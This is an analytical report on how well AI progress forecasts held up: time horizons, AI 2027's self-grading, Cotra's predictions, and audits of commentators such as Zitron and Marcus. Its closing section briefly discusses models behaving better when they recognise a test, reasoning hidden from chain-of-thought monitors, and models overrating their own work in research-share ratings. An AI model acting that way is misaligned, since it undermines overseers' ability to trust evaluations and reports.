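The effect of choosing the wrong trend is easiest to see with time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gave the same tasks to models. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes at a 50% success rate.

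In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, but every 135 days in 2025. They grow 3.3 times in a year at the slower rate and 6.5 times at the faster one. Forecasters had only a few months of data to tell the trends apart. Todd often chose a number halfway between them, which limited his error but would have been wrong whichever trend continued, and progress stayed on the faster one.

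His other error was about what a score means. When scores are low, he writes, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. This follows from the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, on which steady progress multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor in each period.

The FrontierMath record rose from 2% to 40% in about a year. A forecaster who extended that rise in a straight line would have added about 28 points for the first nine months of 2026 and predicted 69%. Measured in odds, the record rose from 0.02 to 0.67, a factor of about 33. Nine more months at that rate would multiply the odds by almost 14, to about 9, which corresponds to a score of 90%. The actual score was 94%, so most of what looked like a sudden leap was a continuation of the previous year's progress.

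Todd reports that he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

### How two of its authors graded AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI fully automates programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. The scenario included many numerical predictions for 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, checked in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

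The pace multiplier is 1 if events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so the multiplier was 2/6, or about 0.33. The multiplier can also compare amounts. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, for a multiplier of about 0.19.

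The overall result in February 2026 was about 0.65. This came from averaging the predictions within each category, such as revenue or benchmarks, and then combining the categories. Counting every prediction equally instead gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

Suppose one category has four predictions, all exactly on pace (a score of 1), and another has a single prediction at 0.3. Averaging the two categories gives 0.65, while averaging the five predictions gives 0.86, and their median is 1. The choice of method matters almost as much as the data. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, which makes sense if the four predictions measure nearly the same thing, because counting each one separately would give that thing too much weight.

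A slower pace also moves the scenario's dates. The scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to about 33 months after April 2025. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, these intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.75, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, however, and their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

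The estimate rose with later data. By July 2026, the preliminary figure was 0.75, and Todd cites an update from the group that put it at 0.7 to 0.9. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's annualised revenue that month was around $65 billion.

The forecasters reported two grades for the time horizon on coding tasks. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of the central path in their forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in their originally published graph, which was too steep because of an error. Readers in 2025 saw only the faulty graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the forecasting model.

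The authors also graded their own descriptive passages and found most of them on pace. One passage predicted that AI agents would take instructions through the office chat programs Slack and Teams. They thought this hadn't happened much but still judged the prediction correct in spirit, though an outside judge might have been stricter.

A pace of 0.65 doesn't necessarily mean the authors were too optimistic overall. As Todd points out, the scenario was their modal forecast, the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later. Even the lowest of these figures is hard to reconcile with a stall, because half or two-thirds of the speed of one of the most aggressive forecasts is still very fast progress.

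### Cotra's paired predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. In mid-January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she chose two tasks in each of five areas. In each area, she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing the harder one. In August she checked all ten tasks and published the results on the blog (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

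| Area | Task at 80% | Status in August | Task at 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player's win rate at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not shown, but close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
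| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text game, or a story game, as good as named favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Met "in spirit" |

Cotra's design has an advantage over a single prediction for each area because it can show the direction of her error. If AI managed none of the easier tasks, she was too optimistic, and if it managed most of the harder ones, she was too pessimistic. She expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By August, with more than four months left, it had managed about three and one.

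She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the count alone doesn't establish this. Even if AI completes all five of the easier tasks by December, perfectly calibrated 80% forecasts would produce that result about a third of the time.

The mathematics paper is the hardest to score. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions within a few months, and Cotra first thought this clearly proved her prediction wrong. Others objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, but the task was worded as "write a paper", so it was still open.

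The Slay the Spire task changed slightly between January and August. The original compared AI with a top player, and the review compared it with a top player who had practised for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. By then, AI agents had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models were winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty.

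Cotra used two AI models to help with the scoring, and their assessments sometimes differed. One assessment was that the birthday party had probably already happened without anyone documenting it, but she sided with the other, which called for evidence. She also warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI.

Her numerical forecasts for 2026 were more clearly too low. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of December, and it reached 174 in November. She expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath, and scores passed that level by September. For 2025, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey.

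In January, the longest measured 50% time horizon was just under five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra gave up her forecast after seven weeks. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the figure would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it.

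That condition matters because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as only 19 tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are difficult in a distinct way. A team can divide a year-long project into many shorter jobs, though programmers can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug. An agent that reliably handled 80-hour jobs might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length, and a longer time horizon would no longer mean much.

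### Time horizons on benchmarks and at work

In November 2026, Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known charts of AI progress were badly misleading. He compared benchmark time horizons with new figures on how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he found that the horizon estimated from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal one for matching models and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies. He also found that the gap was growing.

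His largest ratios compare the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That estimate was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

OpenAI's data make the 12 minutes plausible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The rate at which agents succeeded without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

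The usual way to turn such results into a time horizon is to fit the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Two success rates are enough to work out h and b. The table below treats the tasks in the two groups as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

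| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These are rough estimates, particularly at 80%, where the curve extends far below the lengths that OpenAI reported. The estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the results also support his claim that the 80% horizon has barely grown. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. That is close to the benchmark trend, so progress at OpenAI looks fast or almost flat depending on which success rate the analyst picks.

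One possible reason for the difference is that some real tasks are impossible or badly described. If 15% of requests can't succeed, an agent needs to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. Better models would then lengthen the 50% horizon much more than the 80% one. Naam answers the objection about impossible tasks in an addendum.

OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in ability, because researchers may have changed the work they gave the agents. If they handed over harder work as the agents improved, the true gain was larger than the figures show. Success also varied by task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

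Google's data are consistent with Naam's argument. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is weaker because he estimated the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. He lists the suitability of the index as another objection. On METR's own tasks, according to Todd, the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Doubling every 135 days would have brought it to about six hours by September. That is still about 30 times OpenAI's internal figure, in line with Naam's ratio for matching models but far below his ratio of 133.

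Some of the remaining gap comes from what METR measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, rather than for someone who knows the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and METR (2026) had already found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. A 33-fold gap between tidy software tasks and real research is therefore no larger than differences METR had already reported between kinds of work. Gradient Updates, Epoch's newsletter, gives the same reason why AI hasn't taken over many jobs that take only minutes, such as writing emails.

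*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative method tried. However, a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

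On 20 November, the day before Naam's essay, METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check.

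Naam also addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and, according to Newsroom America's summary, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam's criticism of the company for this is fair, because such a large claim needs evidence that other people can examine.

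### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap directly by giving models its own employees' work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tested AI on parts of his job, and it failed all of them. In October, Epoch ran a larger test of six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded their work by the standard it expects of its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

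They give three reasons why benchmarks can make AI look more useful than it is. Designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to mark. And developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark.

Epoch's own test avoids most of these problems, but it has only eleven tasks, all from one research organisation, and the judges were the people whose jobs the test was about. They may have judged the models too harshly, or they may have noticed faults that an automatic marker would miss.

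In November, Epoch tested six newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well the two models did Epoch's work.

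## Scoring a commentator's whole record

Commentators, unlike members of a forecasting panel, choose their own questions and decide how precisely to answer them. They may also publish hundreds of thousands of words. Critics usually judge such a record by quoting from it, and can find a quotation to support almost any verdict.

Ed Zitron's remarks about the AI programming tool Cursor show how a single remark can misrepresent a commentator's record. Zitron runs a public relations firm and argues that the AI industry is a bubble in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, which has more than 80,000 subscribers. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, he described Cursor as a tool that developers like and that "actually makes money". He also said that the company was dying and could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion in 2026 (Tsai 2026, *Ed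 Zitron's AI Predictions*). Depending on which remark they saw, a reader could conclude that Zitron admires Cursor or that he is always wrong.

### What an audit has to decide

An auditor first has to choose which statements to include. Famous blunders are easy to find, but scoring only those would bias the result, because they are famous for being wrong. Including every statement avoids that bias, but the auditor must then decide how to count repeated predictions. Econlib's *99 lead balloons* describes a hypothetical economist who predicts once a month, for 99 months, that an asset bubble will burst, and it bursts in the last month. If each prediction meant "within a month", the economist was right once and wrong 98 times. If the predictions had no dates, the economist could claim 99 successes from one event.

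The auditor also has to separate forecasts from descriptions and opinions, and decide what to do with vague forecasts. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it can inflate the commentator's score. Someone who makes five precise forecasts that come true and 200 vague ones that don't would get a perfect score, so the auditor should publish how many forecasts they left out.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on 147 predictions. Luu checked the list behind that figure and got 7%. The higher figure includes 12 predictions that were counted as correct despite being off by a year or two. Without them it would still be 78%, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about whether the other predictions came true.

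### Luu's review of Zitron

Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in 2026 after seeing a Reddit user's list of the failed ones. The list came from a forum for AI enthusiasts, and Luu suspected that the user might have picked the worst predictions. Luu explains in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the linked posts. He dropped items where ChatGPT had misread the post, most of which would have counted against Zitron. He also dropped predictions that could not fail.

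This was fairer than collecting blunders, but the sample wasn't random. ChatGPT may have favoured predictions that people had already discussed, and people tend to discuss failures.

The table lists several statements that Luu examined and one 2024 statement quoted in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, a critical article that The Argument published in April 2026.

| Zitron's statement | Subject | Outcome |
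|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024: generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" | Capability | Wrong |
| November 2024: Meta is "kind of a dying company" | Finance | No date, but revenue grew 22% in 2025 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users is absurd | Use | Wrong; Gemini had 750 million by the end of 2025 |
| Cursor can't plausibly sell for $10 billion | Finance | Wrong; it sold for $60 billion |
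| The AI bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" | Finance | Wrong; no crash had come by then |
| OpenAI will either collapse or raise a lot more money | Finance | Right, but nearly certain in advance |
| January 2026: models are "basically the same" as a year earlier | Capability | False, but not a forecast |

Zitron was extremely confident that Gemini would miss Google's user target, which he called so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini beat the target by 50%, and SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported the next milestone in August. User numbers are a poor measure of a model's quality, because Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its other products. But Zitron had accused Google of forcing AI into everything, so he should have expected it to reach the target easily.

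The prediction about OpenAI shows why an auditor has to read the original post. The Reddit user recorded it as a forecast that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months and marked it as a failure. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI did raise the money. Luu rejected the Reddit user's verdict, but he didn't credit Zitron with a success either, because OpenAI itself expected its costs to exceed its revenue, and a company in that position has to find money or fail.

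Luu mistakenly scored one of Zitron's predictions as a claim about GPT-5, until a reader pointed out that Zitron was probably writing about GPT-4.5. Luu reread the post, agreed and corrected the entry, though he still found Zitron's wording unclear. The difference matters because GPT-4.5 was a much better test of larger pretraining runs than GPT-5, and a prediction that failed for one could have held for the other.

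Luu expected his review to contain more errors, and said that several people rating the predictions independently would score them better. His open contempt for Zitron's work is another reason to want a second judge. Luu also inferred probabilities from Zitron's tone, and would put some of the predictions at 99.9999% or higher. Those figures are too extreme, because Zitron never gave them and exaggeration is part of his style. Any Brier score for Zitron would depend on the inferred probabilities, although the outcomes in the table don't.

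### Capability claims and financial claims

Many of Zitron's claims are about money and should be scored separately from his claims about what models can do. A company can go out of business while its technology succeeds, as Pets.com did in the dot-com crash. Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, the effects of their existing models would continue.

Zitron's record on capability is poor. Simianwords, a user of the forum Hacker News, compiled a collection of his statements. In one from 2024, Zitron wrote that he saw no signs that the transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, could do significantly more than it already did. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. In another, he claimed that waiting a year would not truly fix AI video. One of his defenders replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant "a viable business", which turns a claim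 about capability into one about finance after the result is known.

He also repeatedly said that models had already stopped improving. In December 2024 he wrote that generative AI's products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models had "the same efficacy" as a year before. Luu left these statements out of his list because they are about the past. But they are stall claims, and easier to check than forecasts because nobody has to wait for the result. The January statement was false, because the best scores on all five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey rose sharply during 2025.

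Together, the two statements imply that models didn't improve between December 2023 and January 2026. Luu acknowledges that this reading may be too literal. Someone who says loosely that nothing changed in a year may mean that little changed, and several years of small changes can add up. Luu also notes that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

The financial record is more mixed. Zitron's date for the end of the bubble was wrong, but AI companies could still prove to be bad investments. The Argument cites an Epoch AI analysis that found OpenAI made money from running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. One reader quoted by Tsai expects programmers to move much of their work to cheaper open models, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic unable to pay for their commitments. Rapid revenue growth so far doesn't refute either concern.

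Zitron's financial case in 2024 depended on his view of AI capability. He argued that AI companies would run out of investors' money unless their models became much better. The Argument accepts that reasoning and points out that the models did become much better. By 2026, it says, he was relying more on accusations that the companies misreport their revenue. Those accusations aren't forecasts, and reliable financial accounts could settle them.

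Zitron's own figures need checking too. Luu quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue left out the first ten days of February, counted the first ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one.

Zitron explained how he reached his view in a November 2025 interview with the Carnegie Endowment. He had looked for profits from AI, found that companies would not discuss them, and then read that OpenAI might lose $5 billion in 2024. That is a reasonable basis for doubting a business, but not for predicting what its models will be able to do. When the radio programme On the Media asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, he answered, "I feel it in my soul", according to a Wired profile excerpted by Longreads (2025).

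Pixel Envy's September 2026 blog post *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* reports that when Vanity Fair later asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. In the same interview, he estimated that language models were probably a $30-billion-a-year industry without "all of the insane financialization". OpenAI and Anthropic together had already passed $100 billion in annualised revenue, but nobody can check his estimate without knowing which part of that revenue he would exclude.

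Luu also quotes Zitron as deciding that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time" and that he should instead define what the bubble popping would mean. A definition would improve his forecast, but without a date the forecast can come true but can never fail. Luu found that Zitron made fewer dated predictions after that.

### The 2,218 claims in Marcus's newsletter

A much larger audit, from March 2026, covered Gary Marcus's newsletter. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, the Hacker News user davegoldblatt used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts published since May 2022, and to score each claim against the evidence available on 2 March 2026.

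The audit used two separate pipelines. In one, Claude judged each claim. In the other, ChatGPT sorted the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents published by AI companies, as a more cautious check. The audit then reconciled the results.

Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He did best with specific technical criticisms, such as those about security weaknesses. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations, which are facts that a model invents, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. The remaining claims in each group include some with mixed or open verdicts. The evidence went most strongly against the claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he made more of them even as the contradictions accumulated.

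The main objection was that no human had verified the verdicts. One commenter found that Claude had marked as "supported" the claim that the names of Tesla's driving software could cause deaths. The dataset gave no reason or source for the verdict. In reply, davegoldblatt mentioned US safety investigations that would support it, but agreed that the evidence for any single claim amounted to "Claude said so" and that the dataset was closer to a first draft.

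The two pipelines' agreement on the clearest groups of claims is only slightly reassuring, because Claude and ChatGPT were trained on much of the same text and may share mistakes. The company documents could also have biased ChatGPT against Marcus, because companies rarely publish confirmation of their critics' claims. A person could estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of 200 verdicts. If 10% of the sample were wrong, the rate for the whole set would probably lie between 6% and 14%.

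Even perfect verdicts would be weak evidence of whether Marcus was right to expect a stall. Another commenter listed some of the statements marked as supported, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand," which is true but isn't a forecast. His more serious claims about present flaws have the same weakness as his GPT-4 predictions, since chatbots would be inventing facts in 2026 whether or not progress had stopped in 2022.

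A commentator who makes 90 true statements about current flaws and 10 predictions of a stall, all of them false, will score 90%. The dataset records each claim's type and time horizon, which could help to separate forecasts from other claims. Two entries quoted in the discussion, for example, are a description and a claim about causes, and neither has a time horizon. Anyone could rescore the dataset using only the forecasts. A commenter on frontpage suggested going further by giving less credit to a true claim when Marcus uses it to support a false one.

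### Grading oneself

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition grades each prediction, with a reason for the verdict, and leaves the original wording unchanged. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

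How partial successes are counted can change the score considerably. Of the ten predictions in the 2025 edition, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. Counting partials as misses gives a score of 20%, giving them half credit, as the authors do, gives 45%, and counting them as hits gives 70%. The authors advise readers to treat their partials with suspicion.

They were better at predicting what companies would do with AI (75% with half credit) than at predicting investment or geopolitics (38% each), although each 38% figure comes from only four predictions. They say that many of their misses were right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They scored this as a miss and did not change the score when it later came true. They say that being early should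 count against a prediction with a one-year deadline.

Marcus grades his own predictions more generously than the State of AI Report grades its own. In 2025 he judged that his predictions about GPT-4 had largely held true, while the report marks a third of its predictions as misses. The report's predictions could fail more easily because they included thresholds and deadlines, which Marcus mostly left out, so its misses don't make it a worse forecaster than he is.

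An AI that scores a commentator's record still needs a sensible grading scale. The technology writer Daniel Miessler had his AI assistant score his statements since 2016. He writes in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* that the first version used ten grades, and readers noticed that seven of them were different ways of being right. The second version uses five grades and gives no credit for predictions that are still open.

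### How safe predictions hide bold failures

In his review of futurists, Luu gave Bryan Caplan 100% for accuracy, but explained that he had mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. This record is useful to someone deciding whether to bet against Caplan, but it doesn't show that he can predict unusual events. He was badly wrong about how soon AI would pass his midterm.

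Brier scores have the same weakness when forecasters choose their own questions. Suppose a commentator makes ten bold forecasts at 95% and they all fail. Each one scores 0.95², so the average is about 0.90, which is terrible. The commentator also makes 990 forecasts at 99.9% about things that are almost certain, such as that OpenAI will still have competitors next week, and they all come true. Each of these scores 0.001², or one millionth. The average over all 1,000 forecasts is

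(10 × 0.9025 + 990 × 0.000001) / 1,000 ≈ 0.009

which looks superb. The commentator can also truthfully advertise a 99% success rate. Someone who answered only the ten hard questions, and said 50% each time, would score 0.25 and appear to be much worse.

Luu argues that a commentator could make any number of predictions like the one that OpenAI would collapse or raise money. Success on these would not show whether the bold predictions that made the commentator famous were right.

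An auditor can deal with this by scoring the bold forecasts separately, but then has to decide which ones are bold. Another method is to compare the commentator with a baseline forecaster on the same questions, using a skill score:

skill = 1 − (commentator's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A positive skill score means the commentator beat the baseline. Suppose the baseline forecaster also gives 99.9% to the 990 easy questions but 50% to the ten hard ones. The baseline's average is about 0.0025, so the commentator's skill score is 1 − 0.0090/0.0025, or about −2.6. Both forecasters got the easy questions right, so those questions no longer obscure the commentator's failures on the hard ones.

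The State of AI Report has no such baseline. It argues that its 48% hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. This is plausible, but nobody recorded how unlikely the events seemed at the time. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if outside forecasters had given the events an average chance of 20%, but poor if the average had been 60%. A forecasting panel could provide this baseline for the next edition by giving a probability for each prediction before publication.

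## How to write alignment-relevant capability forecasts that can be scored

Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. We can learn little about it from general claims about scaling, because a model can become more capable without becoming harder to control, and vice versa. Forecasts about a few particular abilities are more useful.

One capability relevant to alignment is automating AI research. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, new models could arrive faster than people can test them. Another is helping with biological or cyber attacks, which could let a small group do damage that used to require many specialists. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers both kinds of attack and draws on tests of more than 30 systems.

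Two other abilities affect how far people can trust the tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. A model that can reason without showing its reasoning is harder to supervise, because developers check models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, wrote that reading this reasoning offers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but warned that the chance might not last.

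### OpenAI's risk ratings

The AI Digest survey included four questions about such abilities, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. Under a 2023 policy, the company rated each of four areas as low, medium, high or critical. The probabilities and results below come from Epoch AI, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
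|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The persuasion question was void because OpenAI removed that category from its policy in April 2025. Had it counted, the average would have been 0.28 if the rating had risen and 0.23 if it had not, so that question would have decided whether the median forecast beat always answering 50%.

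When a question is settled by a company's own rating, the company can void the question by rewriting its policy, even unintentionally. A fallback source would have helped, such as an outside experiment on how much models change people's opinions.

The forecasters' worst miss was on biological and similar threats. A model could earn the "high" rating either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving people with only basic training enough help to create a threat. Many participants argued that models would not come up with truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the second condition was enough by itself, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met it. When a question has two conditions and either is enough, forecasters should start with the one that is easier to meet.

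### When AI would match virologists

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a larger error of the same kind. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

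Most of the experts expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 appears to have done it in April 2025, within months of the survey. On the full test, o3 scored about 44%, while virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Models must already have been close when the experts answered, so the experts partly misjudged what models could already do. Anyone posing such a question should first run the best available model on the test and show forecasters the score.

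The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. These estimates can't be scored in a reasonable time. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so that outcome would hardly favour either estimate. Forecasts about the test were useful because a result could quickly contradict them, though answering questions about experiments is easier than carrying them out.

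### "Scaling has stalled"

Each of the three vague claims below can become a forecast with full resolution criteria and a probability. The probabilities are examples, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and keep the criteria.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious measure for the claim that scaling has stalled. The record score has recently risen by 14 points a year. Half that rate would take it from 174 in November 2026 to 181 in November 2027, so a forecaster could define a stall as no model scoring above 181 by then.

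> There is a 20% probability that no model released to the public by 9 November 2027 will score more than seven points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both scores are the ones Epoch AI shows on 31 December 2027. A point is one-twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and GPT-5's. An arbitrator chosen in advance settles disputes and, if Epoch no longer publishes the index, recalculates it from public benchmark scores using Epoch's published method.

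The question uses the gap between two named models instead of the number 181 because Epoch fits all the scores together, so new benchmarks could change an old model's score. Epoch could also change the units, but a point defined by the gap keeps its meaning.

The threshold could be missed even if the underlying pace of progress doesn't change. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about six points ahead of the trend, which reaches only about 182 in November 2027. If that lead was a lucky early release, the record could rise by just eight points over the year while staying on trend, and a small delay to one model would then count as a stall. The example gives 20% rather than something lower because of this risk.

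A two-year forecast would make the sceptic wait longer for a result, but it would better distinguish continued growth on trend from a slowdown. By November 2028, the trend reaches about 196, while growth at half that rate from 174 would reach 188.

Neither version tests whether larger pretraining runs still help, so a sceptic who means pretraining needs a separate question.

### "AI will automate AI research"

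Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts Claude's share of the company's research and development work in August 2026 at 26%. That figure seems ideal for this claim.

But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure. Epoch found that models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people, so Claude may overrate its own work. If the company switches to a newer rating model, part of any rise could come from that switch. As with code, the share could also rise without people doing any less, for example if Claude ran thousands of small experiments that nobody would have bothered to run.

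Staff opinion is not a safe substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the survey's sample size and wording, and because it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

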